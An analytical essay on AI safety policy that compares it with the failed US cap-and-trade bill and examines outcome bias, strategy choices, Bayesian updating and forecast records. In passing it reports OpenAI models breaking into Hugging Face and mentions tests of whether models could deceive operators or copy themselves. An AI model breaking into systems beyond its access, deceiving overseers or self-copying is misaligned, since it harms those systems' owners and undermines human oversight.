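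Skocpol's reply in Grist, *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate*, points out that more than two dozen Democratic senators voted in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. Democrats then held 58 seats and could lose only eight of those votes and still pass a bill through reconciliation. Some of them might have supported the climate bill, but they had publicly rejected the only procedure that could have passed it without Republicans. Skocpol also doubts that health care pushed the climate bill aside, because the climate bill moved through the House faster in 2009 and Obama helped find the last votes for it.

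Lobbying probably made some difference. Companies spent more than $700 million on lobbying for or against the bill, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from an energy institute at the University of Chicago. Ashwin Rode and a co-author used share prices to work out which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill. As emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains, they compared these prices with a prediction market on whether the bill would become law. They estimated that lobbying cut its chances from 55 to 42 percent. The chance of failure therefore rose from 45 to 58 percent, and the formula used above for the 2024 election gives lobbying's share of the failure:

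(58 − 45) / 58 ≈ 22%

The expected winners spent more on lobbying than the expected losers, but the expected losers' spending was more effective per dollar. The figure depends on a model of how lobbying works, so it is only a rough estimate.

### Public concern and the recession

Public concern dropped while Congress was debating the bill. Pew Research Center's *Fewer Americans See Solid Evidence of Global Warming* reported that 57 percent of Americans saw solid evidence of warming in October 2009, down from 71 percent in April 2008. The figure had been 77 percent in 2006, according to the Washington Examiner's *Poll*. Jon Krosnick of Stanford, whose own polls had consistently found about 80 percent since 1997, told the Associated Press (2009) that Pew's result was "implausible". But Gallup, which has asked a different question for decades, also found a sharp fall.

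| Year | Americans who worry "a great deal" about global warming | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 26% | Senate had rejected a first cap-and-trade bill |
| 2007 | 41% | IPCC report and Gore's film |
| 2010 | 28% | Climate bill failing in the Senate |
| 2011 | 25% | Republicans had won the House |
| 2017 | 45% | Trump's first year in office |
| 2020 | 46% | Highest figure in the series |
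| 2023 | 39% | A year after the Inflation Reduction Act |
| 2026 | 44% | Trump reversing federal climate policy |

The figures for 2004, 2007 and 2010 are also in The Journalist's Resource, and those from 2011 onwards are from Gallup.

One explanation for the fall is the recession that began in late 2007. *Declining public concern about climate change* (Scruggs and Benegal, 2012) found that concern fell as much in Europe as in the United States between April 2008 and September 2009. Fox News and the Tea Party can't explain the fall in Europe. Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy Design* (2013) adds that Google searches for "global warming" fell in states where unemployment was rising.

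Other researchers blame politicians for the decline. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins found in *Shifting public opinion on climate change* that campaigning by political leaders and advocacy groups had a large effect on concern between 2002 and 2010, while extreme weather had none. A later study, described in E&E News' *Skepticism soared during the last recession. Will it again?*, followed about 1,000 people from 2008 to 2011. It found that people lost interest in climate policy where their member of Congress voted against environmental bills, and that those hit hardest by unemployment or falling house prices did not lose more interest than others.

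These findings don't fully contradict each other, because a comparison between harder-hit and luckier Americans would miss any gloom that affected the whole country equally. The timing doesn't settle the question either. Skocpol stresses that concern began falling in mid-2007, before the recession, but 14 of the 20 points in Pew's decline came after April 2008, when the economy and the political fight were both getting worse.

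Even if the recession explains much of the fall in concern, it probably did not cause the bill's defeat. The House passed Waxman–Markey during the slump, and Congress passed an equally ambitious health law nine months later. Cap-and-trade legislation also lacked 60 Senate votes in 2008, before most of the fall in concern. Given the filibuster, the lack of Republican votes and opposition from coal- and oil-state Democrats are enough to explain the defeat.

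### After the defeat

In the past decade, worry about climate change has dropped below 40 percent only once, to 39, which is close to its 2007 peak. In 2011, however, the earlier surge would have looked temporary, because worry had fallen to 25 percent, one point below its 2004 level. Myron Ebell of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes climate regulation, described the decline as part of a "long-term slide of this issue into irrelevance" in the institute's *Public interest in climate change declining, but unaffected by recent scandals*. His forecast proved wrong within a few years.

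This second, higher level helps campaigners less than it seems to, because Republicans have become less worried. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans think the federal government does too little about climate change. High concern has not made the issue a priority either. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes climate change as in the background of that year's elections, behind prices, war and AI.

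Policy followed several different paths:

| Policy | Main method | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| State carbon markets, from 2009 in the north-east and 2013 in California | Cap-and-trade | Continued, though some states left and returned |
| Clean Power Plan, 2015 | EPA limits on power plants | The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and Trump's EPA repealed it in 2019 |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Subsidies, mostly tax credits | Congress ended or shortened many of the credits in 2025 |

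State climate policy came closest to a lasting increase. Ten north-eastern states started a carbon market for power plants in 2009, while Congress was still debating a national one. New Jersey left the market under a Republican governor and rejoined under a Democrat. California passed its climate law in 2006, opened its own carbon market after the federal bill had failed, and in 2025 extended that market to 2045. In April 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to act against state climate laws, eight months before he issued a similar order against state AI laws.

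Federal regulation looks more like a series of spikes. Obama asked Congress for a market-based climate bill again in 2013, but the United States Studies Centre's *Obama's brown agenda* correctly said that cap-and-trade was "not coming back". Obama then used the power to regulate greenhouse gases that the Supreme Court had recognised in 2007. His Clean Power Plan set emissions targets for each state's power plants but never took effect. Power companies still reached its 2030 target about a decade early, mainly because gas, wind and solar power had become cheaper.

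Congress acted again in August 2022 with the Inflation Reduction Act, which contained roughly $370 billion for energy and climate but no general price on carbon. Skocpol had expected the next opportunity after 2016 and advised campaigners to prepare a cap whose revenue would go back to citizens in cheques. The Act passed the Senate 51–50 through reconciliation, with no Republican votes. Joe Manchin, a Democrat from coal-mining West Virginia, had rejected an earlier plan to fine electricity companies that moved too slowly but accepted the subsidies. Grunwald had anticipated much of this in 2013, when he pointed out that Obama's 2009 stimulus had put $90 billion into clean energy through ordinary deal-making.

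The subsidies were easier to pass than a carbon price but did not last long either. Trump's 2025 budget law, the same bill from which the Senate removed the AI moratorium, ended or shortened many of them after less than three years. Congress had created the tax credits by a simple majority and could remove them the same way. Trump's administration also eased standards for coal plants, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Americans’ View Of Environment Hits New Low Ahead Of Earth Day*. It also moved to withdraw the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which is the basis for the agency's power to regulate them.

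Climate policy therefore supports different answers depending on the measure. Public worry came in waves and stayed above its earlier low only after the second. Carbon markets lasted in the states that wanted them, while federal policy changed with the party in power.

### What AI and climate policy have in common

AI safety advocates and climate campaigners both began by persuading elites. This strategy is risky because politicians who agree in private have no reason to stay loyal when opponents organise, as McCain showed. David Roberts, who covered the climate fight for Grist, concluded that campaigners had mistaken favourable polls for organised support. Leicht has said much the same of AI safety. SB 1047 had a broader coalition behind it than USCAP, but one governor's veto still stopped it.

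Companies asked for regulation in both climate and AI policy, although this is often thought to make AI different. Duke Energy, which burned a great deal of coal, helped write the USCAP plan. Companies could support a climate law in general and fight its details, much as OpenAI proposed licensing in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 a year later.

Party politics on AI only partly resembles that on climate so far. In September 2026, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to think AI was developing too fast, while the gap on Pew's climate question is 56 points. The questions differ, but voters are clearly less divided on AI. However, Republican politicians turned against climate policy well before their voters did, so Republican voters' moderate opinions on AI today offer limited reassurance.

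Leicht sees the gap between early costs and late benefits as a weakness of AI safety rules. That gap was a severe problem for cap-and-trade, because families would have paid more for electricity immediately to prevent damage decades later. It is a smaller problem for frontier regulation, whose direct costs fall on a few companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Opponents of frontier regulation have to warn of slower growth or Chinese competition, which are harder to convert into a household cost like the $3,100 a year cited against cap-and-trade.

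### Where the comparison breaks down

The most important difference between AI and climate policy is that there are few frontier AI developers. A carbon price affects every power plant and refinery, and these are important employers in many states. This is why 44 House Democrats voted against Waxman–Markey. Few senators have a frontier laboratory in their state. Data centres are more widespread, but many local voters want to keep them out, whereas hardly anyone wanted to keep coal mines out of West Virginia. The AI industry can still buy influence, as industry did with $700 million in 2009, but fewer legislators have voters who depend on it.

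AI incidents may also persuade people more easily than weather does. Nobody can prove that a company caused a particular storm, and Skocpol doubts that disasters convince anyone who doesn't already believe in global warming. By contrast, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. But an obvious culprit isn't always enough to get a law passed. When BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, the spill made the climate bill harder to pass, because the compromise depended on concessions to oil-state senators. Environmental groups disagreed about what to demand instead, and none of them had another bill with a coalition behind it.

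AI politics has moved faster than climate politics did. California passed a weaker frontier bill a year after the veto of SB 1047, and Congress was considering strict bills three years after the surge. But AI's speed may also make delay more harmful. A twelve-year delay from that veto would last until September 2036. A climate campaigner writing in *Notes from the other existential risk* found the debates about AI familiar and warned that people working on AI safety might have less time to learn. Cheaper technology reduced American emissions while Congress did nothing, but falling costs in AI would put dangerous capabilities within reach of more people.

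Other writers have used climate policy as a guide for AI rules. The World Economic Forum article argues that AI governance is stuck where climate policy was before cap-and-trade, relying on national strategies and voluntary commitments, and suggests that permit auctions could pay for audits in poorer countries. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* draws on the energy industry's rapid changes to argue against leaving AI to the market. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* is less ambitious. It notes that carbon pricing proved hard to enact and that most progress came from a mix of efficiency standards, subsidies and research grants, and concludes that AI safety may have to rely on a similar mix.

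The history since 2010 supports what *Second Thoughts* says about which policies legislators will pass. But a patchwork of policies works better for emissions than for catastrophic risk from AI. Every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same harm, so a policy that covers half of all emissions does roughly half as much good as one that covers them all, and companies can trade permits without making anyone less safe. But one badly secured AI model could cause a catastrophe even if every other developer were careful.

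## Judging the 2023 strategy by outcomes or by what was known then

Critics of the 2023 strategy know that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and that Trump won the 2024 election, but the advocates had to choose their strategy before either happened. Blaming them for results they couldn't have foreseen would be outcome bias, the mistake of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people could know when they made it. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to think, once the result is known, that it was more predictable than it was. If a fair coin lands tails, someone with hindsight bias thinks tails was always likely, while someone with outcome bias may agree that the coin was fair and still call it foolish to have bet on heads.

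### The experiments on outcome bias and hindsight bias

The classic study of outcome bias is Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8 percent of patients. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same. Of eight students asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

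The students might have suspected that a doctor whose patient died had missed something. Baron and Hershey therefore repeated the test with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody could have known more than the odds. A man chose an 80 percent chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated this choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

The last experiment used 111 students in a class on decision-making. Each imagined a partner who drew a card from one of two decks and won $20 for both of them if it was red. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the partner tried the unknown deck first and then switched. Switching made more sense after a loss, because a black card suggested that the unknown deck held fewer red ones. Yet when the partner lost both times, 12 of 29 students became less willing to let the partner choose for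 them again, and three became more willing. When the partner won both times, 13 became more willing and one became less willing. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a replication of the first experiment, found the same bias among 692 people.

In the founding study of hindsight bias, published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), Fischhoff gave students a short account of a historical event or a therapy case with four possible outcomes. Some students also read that a particular outcome had happened, which was often untrue, while the others learned nothing more. For the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, students who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Reading that an outcome had happened raised the estimate of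 its likelihood in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Students in a second experiment were asked to answer as if they did not know the result. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average, so they could not simply set the knowledge aside. The evidence for this effect is less consistent than for outcome bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat the 1975 study, lists one success, with 890 people, and two failures.

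Fischhoff also found that the reported result changed which facts students thought important. Those who had read of a British victory gave more weight to the officers having learned caution than those who had read of a Gurkha victory. The same could easily happen with AI policy. After Trump's victory, his promise to cancel Biden's order looks like an obvious warning. If Harris had won, people might remember that Biden had kept Trump's AI orders and conclude that such policies usually survive.

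### When a bad result is evidence of a bad decision

A bad result can still count against a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that outsiders often don't know what the decision-maker knew, and a failure may suggest that the warning signs were there. How strongly it suggests this depends on how much more often bad decisions fail than good ones:

odds of a bad decision after a failure = odds before × (failure rate of bad decisions / failure rate of good decisions)

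The absence of a federal frontier law in 2024 is almost no evidence against the people who campaigned for one. Suppose that 30 percent of campaigns for a federal law are badly judged, and that these fail 99 percent of the time while well-judged ones fail 94 percent of the time. A failure then raises the chance that a campaign was badly judged only from 30 to 31 percent. Failure is much stronger evidence when good judgement usually prevents it, as in bridge design. If 30 percent of designs are careless, and careless designs collapse 20 percent of the time and careful ones 1 percent, a collapse raises the chance that the design was careless from 30 to about 90 percent.

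Failures are better evidence of how good a decision was when they recur in similar circumstances or when the person who made it keeps their reasons secret. Many advocates published their reasons, so critics can check what they wrote at the time and rely less on the results.

### What people wrote and knew at the time

Two years before the surge, Stix and Maas (2021) warned in *Bridging the Gap* that political moods might plausibly shift "within the coming years and decades", making progress much harder. They also thought the window for shaping AI policy was closing, as public perceptions hardened and interest groups settled on their positions. They proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for when people back the same practical measure but disagree about the reasons for it. For example, researchers worried about bias and researchers worried about catastrophe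 could support the same policy without settling which danger mattered more.

Advocates who took this advice had a reason to hurry, because the paper predicted that some early gains would last. They also had a reason to seek the broad alliances that Leicht and Ball later blamed for making AI safety look left-wing. Stix and Maas worried that officials would dismiss a divided field as a set of interest groups, but did not discuss the risk that a united field might become associated with one party.

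Optimism peaked in early November 2023. Two days after Biden signed his executive order, Barnett (2023) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* that substantial regulation would probably come by default as AI became more powerful, so advocates should worry less about whether governments would regulate and more about whether they would do it well. Barnett estimated a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting deception by the most powerful models. The 2025 reversal does not refute this forecast, which has eight years left to run.

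The main reply to Barnett was that the policies of 2023 "did not 'just happen'" and took a great deal of work, much of it by people concerned with AI safety. Another comment distinguished general AI rules from rules on catastrophic risk. China regulated deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and generative AI although worries about extinction had less influence there, and the EU drafted its AI Act before those worries were widespread. But key parts of Biden's order seemed to owe a lot to worries about extinction. Later events fit this distinction well, since general AI legislation continued in the states after the federal reporting duty ended.

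Some readers also saw that the surge might not last. Harrison Durland, commenting on Barnett's post, asked for base rates on how often political talk leads to action, and feared that officials would weaken their plans and move on to the next crisis. Another commenter gave a 40 percent chance that by late 2025 respected people in AI safety would consider the order largely unhelpful or disappointing. Anyone who read the discussion could see these doubts about the order, though most people in it did not share them.

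Betting odds also pointed to a serious risk. At the end of August 2023, MNI's *Betting Markets Continue To See Biden As Slight Favourite To Win* gave Biden a 34.6 percent chance of winning the election and Trump 27.6 percent. By 12 November Trump was ahead. Benzinga (2023) listed odds at which a $100 bet on Trump would win $137, which implies a chance of 100/237, or 42 percent. Biden's odds implied 33 percent. Bookmakers build their profit into such odds, so their true estimates were slightly lower.

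How often new presidents revoke their predecessors' orders was soon beside the point, because Trump announced what he would do. At a rally in Iowa weeks after Biden signed the order, he promised to cancel it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. Suppose Trump had a 40 percent chance of winning. The estimates used earlier for the reporting duty, a 95 percent chance of losing it under Trump and 10 percent otherwise, then give

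(0.40 × 0.95) + (0.60 × 0.10) = 0.44

or a 44 percent chance of losing it by the end of 2025. Before the promise, someone who thought Trump as likely to keep the order as to revoke it would have put the figure at 26 percent. The chance was higher still if another Republican might have won and done the same.

Anthropic added a deadline in October 2024, when it called on governments to act within eighteen months. That period ended in April 2026, the same month the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The timing was impressive, but one accurate forecast could be luck.

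### The plan of 2024

*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on LessWrong, describes the plan for AI safety as its author understood it in mid-2024. It had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly through companies' voluntary promises to pause if their models proved too dangerous, and through government rules on which dangers were unacceptable.
2. Build AI systems that could speed up research, and align or control them well enough to get useful work from them.
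3. Use that work to solve the remaining technical and policy problems.

The author thought the third step had received the least attention. Many people hoped to improvise when the time came.

The plan assumed that nobody could stop AI development soon, but that there might be enough political will for companies to accept conditional limits. None of the four key assumptions in the account concerns who would win the election, although by then Trump had already promised to cancel Biden's order. A commenter objected that this was one group's plan and that others in the field had deliberately pursued different ones.

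By 2026, *Have we already lost?* described much of the policy side as a failure. Most companies had made weaker promises than Anthropic, and Anthropic had then loosened its own. AI was also progressing faster than the plan allowed for. On election night, the author had concluded that AI governance was now in "hard mode". Of these setbacks, only the last depended on the election. Competition between companies made it foreseeable that unenforced promises would be weak.

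The author wrote this account two years later, so it is weaker evidence than documents from the time. Fischhoff describes a study of people who had predicted what would happen on Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When asked afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. An author who feels naive in 2026 may have had more or fewer doubts in 2024 than the account suggests.

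### Pushing for a law now or waiting

Suppose an advocacy group in late 2023 can either push for a binding law immediately or build institutions and wait for a better moment. The best choice depends on whether the group will get another opportunity. The values below are illustrative, and each is an average that includes the chance of failure.

| Strategy | This is the only opening | Other openings follow |
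|---|---|---|
| Push for binding law now | 5 | 1 |
| Build institutions and wait | 1 | 4 |

If p is the chance that there will be no other opening, the expected payoffs are

push: 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p

wait: 1p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

Pushing is better when 1 + 4p is greater than 4 − 3p, which means p is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. Pushing can therefore be better even if a single opening is slightly less likely than not, because the group has more to lose by missing its only chance than by acting too early.

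Two changes to the payoffs matter most. If dangerous AI arrives soon, a law passed at the next opening has less time to help, so the 4 for waiting should be lower. Call this payoff W. And if pushing now creates a backlash that makes later laws harder to pass, the 1 for pushing should fall by some cost c. The threshold becomes

p = (W − 1 + c) / (W + 3 + c)

| Situation | W | c | Push if the chance of a single opening is above |
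|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 0 | 43% |
| AI advances fast, so a later law is worth half as much | 2 | 0 | 20% |
| Pushing causes a costly backlash | 4 | 2 | 56% |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 43% |
| An early defeat makes a later law easier | 4 | −1 | 33% |

This helps explain why people who agreed about politics could disagree about strategy. It could be sensible to push despite a real risk of backlash if you expected dangerous models within a few years, or to wait if you expected them in 2045. The last row fits California, where the veto of SB 1047 led to the expert report behind SB 53.

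Expected timelines also affect p, because a new opening only helps if it comes before the danger. If there is a 15 percent chance of a new opening each year, the chance of none is 44 percent over five years (0.85⁵) and 20 percent over ten. So in the original example, pushing is slightly better if the group thinks it has five years, and waiting is better if it thinks it has ten.

A new opening came in 2026, less than three years after the first. If the chance of an opening was 15 percent a year, the chance of one within three years was 39 percent. The 2026 opening does not by itself show that advocates who had pushed because they thought another opening unlikely were wrong about the odds.

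The example makes the choice look starker than it was, since the movement supported the safety institutes and SB 1047 at the same time. Waiting for the next political opening also requires work, because an unprepared group gains little from it. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends preparing plans and staff for a sudden change in what politicians will consider, which would most likely follow an AI disaster.

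### Relying on an executive order

By the end of 2023, supporters of Biden's order could foresee that it might be lost, but they could not have known that it would be. Burrowes reports in *President Race On Knife-Edge Ahead Of Harris-Trump Debate* that even in September 2024, forecasts ranged from a 55 percent chance of a Harris victory to a 65 percent chance of a Trump victory. With odds so close to even, the election result is weak evidence about the judgement of anyone who supported the order.

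The strategy was also better than the alternatives. A bill in Congress had perhaps a 6 percent chance of passing, while a reporting duty had a 56 percent chance of surviving until the end of 2025. Much of what the order required of federal agencies had to be done only once, and they had largely done it by the time Trump revoked the order, as the Star Tribune's *Trump signs executive order on developing artificial intelligence ‘free from ideological bias’* reports. Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025) cites Stanford research that found agencies made better progress on the requirements of Biden's order than on those of Trump's earlier AI orders.

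The mistake would have been to treat the reporting duty as permanent. From December 2023, advocates had more than a year to prepare for losing it, for example by asking companies to commit by contract to keep reporting or by getting similar duties into state law. California's frontier-safety law created such duties, but only after the federal one had ended.

### Backing SB 1047

When advocates chose to back SB 1047 in early 2024, a state bill was a reasonable bet because AI bills did much better in the states than in Congress. Shortly before the veto, prediction markets gave it only a 33 percent chance, but that was still far better than the chances of any federal frontier bill.

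Large companies' opposition to an enforceable bill and the trouble with the perjury clause in the early draft were both foreseeable. If the bill's sponsors had shown the text to developers of open models before introducing it, they would probably have heard the objections that critics raised within weeks of its introduction. This error was avoidable, whatever Newsom later decided.

The veto depended more on luck. It was one person's decision, and a different governor, or the same governor with different allies, might have signed. Newsom's support for SB 53 a year later was also lucky for the advocates. Nothing suggests that they planned to lose the first bill in order to win the second, so giving them full credit for what followed would be outcome bias in their favour.

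### Founding the safety institutes

The institutes were the easiest of the three choices to defend in advance. They were cheap, and Downs's work gave reason to expect them to last. Their work was also promising from the start. Within days of Barnett's post, a commenter noted that the British institute planned to test whether models could deceive their operators or copy themselves. At that point, no one had seen a model do either outside a test.

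Supporters could also see at the time that neither institute had a legal right to examine AI models and that both answered to governments whose priorities might change, so they had no good reason to expect the institutes to act as independent regulators.

Luck helped the American institute more than the British one. Trump could have closed the American institute in January 2025, more than a year before Mythos gave his administration an urgent need for people who could test models. If he had, critics would probably now call the institute a naive bet on one president's goodwill, though the reasons for founding it in 2023 would have been just as good.

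## What a well-calibrated update would have looked like

Advocates who chose well in 2023 could still go wrong afterwards by changing their minds too much or too little. Well-calibrated people assign probabilities that match how often events happen, so about 70 percent of the events they call 70 percent likely occur. To stay calibrated, people have to adjust their probabilities by the right amount when they learn something new.

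The standard method is Bayesian updating, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. Evidence should move belief towards a claim only as far as it is likelier under that claim than under the alternatives. A wet street in the morning normally suggests that it rained overnight. If cleaners hose the street every night, it will be wet either way and says nothing about rain. As a formula:

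new probability = (old probability × chance of the evidence if the claim is true) / (sum of the same product over all the claims)

### Two alleged errors

One alleged error was treating 2023 as the new normal. Leicht made a version of this charge in 2025, when advocates were still using methods that had worked on officials new to the subject. By Bayes' rule, the events of 2023 were poor evidence for a lasting step, because a summit or an executive order that year was about equally likely under the spike, step and waves claims.

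The opposite error was to treat 2025 as the end of AI safety policy. The reversal was strong evidence against a lasting baseline, but people who expected governance activity to come in waves had also predicted a fall, so it was at most weak evidence against their view.

### A worked example

Suppose someone at the end of 2023 gave the spike a probability of 0.4 and the step and waves 0.3 each. These numbers and those below are illustrative. A federal reversal is unlikely if policy has reached a lasting higher level, so its probability under the step is only 0.1. It is more likely under waves (0.4) than under a spike (0.3), because politicians who lose interest in a policy may neglect it without repealing it.

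Multiplying each belief by the matching chance gives 0.12 for the spike, 0.03 for the step and 0.12 for waves. Dividing each product by their total, 0.27, gives the new beliefs. The same procedure then applies to the return of frontier regulation in 2026.

| | Spike | Step | Waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief at the end of 2023 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chance of the 2025 reversal | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
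| Belief after the reversal | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Chance of the 2026 return | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Belief after the return | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The reversal raises belief in the spike only from 40 to 44 percent, because it was just 1.2 times as likely under the spike as under the other two claims combined. A rise to 90 percent would have required it to be 13.5 times as likely. Someone who did jump to 90 percent in 2025, leaving 5 percent each for the step and waves, would still have given the spike 53 percent after the return of 2026.

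Now suppose the reversal was mostly an accident of one election. It would then be nearly as likely under the step as under the other claims, say 0.30 for the spike, 0.25 for the step and 0.30 for the claim that attention comes and goes. Belief in the three claims, in the same order, becomes 0.42, 0.26 and 0.32 after the reversal, and 0.08, 0.31 and 0.61 after the return. The spike ends up about as probable as in the previous calculation, but the step is more than twice as probable. The election's role in the reversal therefore matters mainly for judging whether attention lasts or comes and goes, and has little bearing on whether 2023 was a one-off.

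The result depends most on the 0.05 probability of a return under the spike hypothesis. That may be too low, given how strongly the White House reacted to Claude Mythos Preview. If it were 0.2, the first version of the example would end with 26 percent for the spike, 10 percent for the step and 65 percent for waves.

The 80 percent for waves is also too high, because separate spikes with no rising floor would have produced the same two events. If that possibility made up half of the original 30 percent, it and waves with a rising floor would each end at 40 percent.

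### The record of forecasts

Forecasting sites record what people expected before they knew the results. Metaculus combines estimates from volunteers, while Manifold derives probabilities from bets, mostly in play money. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

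Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) opened on 17 May 2023, the day after Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. Although the senators received the proposal warmly, an early record shows the forecast at 10 percent, and Metaculus put it at 0.1 percent near the deadline. Bettors on Manifold gave higher odds. Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* lists odds from autumn 2024 of 24 percent for the same event and 45 percent for federal regulation of AI development by the end of 2025. The regulation question required a law or order intended to stop companies from publishing models with dangerous capabilities, according to Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*

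Forecasters moved well away from the base rate on SB 1047. In *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, commenters discussed why traders put the chance of a veto so far above the usual rate of about 15 percent. One suggested that Newsom was unusually exposed because he wanted to be president. Going from 15 to 50 percent requires evidence about six times as likely before a veto as before a signature. Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* later put the chance of a veto at 77 percent. Reaching that from 15 percent requires evidence 19 times as likely before a veto, and Newsom's public warning about a "chilling effect" could reasonably account for much of it.

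The fate of Biden's order became easier to predict once Trump and his party had promised to repeal it. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) asked whether the government would revoke or materially amend the order before November 2028, and its forecast reached 89 percent after that promise. Improve the News' *Will Trump rescind Biden's AI safety order?* records that on 8 November 2024 the policy analyst Samuel Hammond predicted a "day one repeal", and Trump did repeal the order on his first day in office.

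Two more questions cover 2025. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* had only ten traders early that year. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* would resolve yes only if Congress passed binding rules on AI itself. Executive orders, research funding and general technology laws did not count.

| Event | Source | Forecast | When | Happened? | Brier score |
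|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences to train large models before 2026 | Metaculus | 10% | Early record | No | 0.01 |
| Licences to train large models before 2026 | Manifold | 24% | Autumn 2024 | No | 0.06 |
| Federal regulation of AI development by end of 2025 | Manifold | 45% | Autumn 2024 | No | 0.20 |
| SB 1047 becomes law | Manifold | 23% | Shortly before the veto | No | 0.05 |
| Biden's order revoked or amended | Metaculus | 89% | Last forecast | Yes | 0.01 |
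| California AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold | 51% | Early 2025 | Yes | 0.24 |
| Binding federal AI law before 2026 | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 1% | Last forecast | No | 0.00 |

The average score is 0.08, or 0.11 without the two last-minute forecasts. That is better than guessing, but we can't tell from seven overlapping questions whether anyone was calibrated. The bettors' 45 percent on federal regulation looks like the error of treating 2023 as normal. The Metaculus forecasters mostly avoided that error on licensing. Bettors gave about even odds to the California outcome that occurred, so the veto of SB 1047 had not convinced them that state regulation was finished.

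Crowd forecasts can also be odd. On 1 November 2025, Metaculus opened and closed a version of an older question about whether developers' duty to report to the government would survive until the end of 2025 if Trump won. Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) gives a probability of 15 percent, although Trump had revoked the order behind that duty more than nine months earlier. The figure was an unweighted average that included bots.

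Longer-range forecasts are a better test of whether people thought AI safety policy was over. In autumn 2024, Manifold bettors gave an 82 percent chance that the United States would have testing and evaluation requirements for frontier models by 2028. Metaculus asked a similar question about mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029, when Trump's term ends. The forecast was 35 percent in mid-2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI* (2025), and fell to 25 percent late that year.

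The two questions differ in wording and in who answered them, so the fall from 82 percent overstates how much any individual changed their mind. Some fall was also justified, because the election had put an opponent of such rules in office for most of the period. But forecasters still gave a one in four chance of mandatory checks within just over three years, so they had not given up on federal safety policy.

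The difficulty of defining a federal AI safety measure complicated forecasts for 2026. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* counts any law or executive order that imposes at least one new safety requirement on a private AI company. The market stood at 26 percent in spring, and Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21 percent that summer, with 820 forecasters. Trump's June order does not appear to qualify because it asked companies to take part voluntarily.

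Yet the government had used export controls to take Anthropic's models out of public use. The Center for American Progress called the result a licensing system that was "voluntary" in name only, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, objected that outsiders could not see which models it covered. If the question resolves No, a forecaster who predicted no new requirement will score well despite one of the strongest federal interventions so far. Anyone who updates on such results has to check whether the question measured formal law or government control.

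### Announcements of the end

The boldest claim that the AI safety movement was over came before the election. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead* (2024), a Bloomberg column republished by Financial Advisor, that people would remember May 2024 as the month the movement died. He cited record share prices, fast product releases and a Senate working group's guidance, which favoured research and keeping ahead of China.

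Most of this was weak evidence about the future of policy. Share prices can rise whether or not Congress will regulate AI in two years. The Senate guidance was more relevant, but Cowen also described hundreds of pending state bills as the biggest obstacle to AI development, which is hard to reconcile with the movement being dead. California's legislature passed SB 1047 three months later. Cowen expected the rush of state bills to end in a coordinated federal approach, as such rushes often had. That could still happen, though in spring 2026 Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* gave it only a 24 percent chance in the current Congress.

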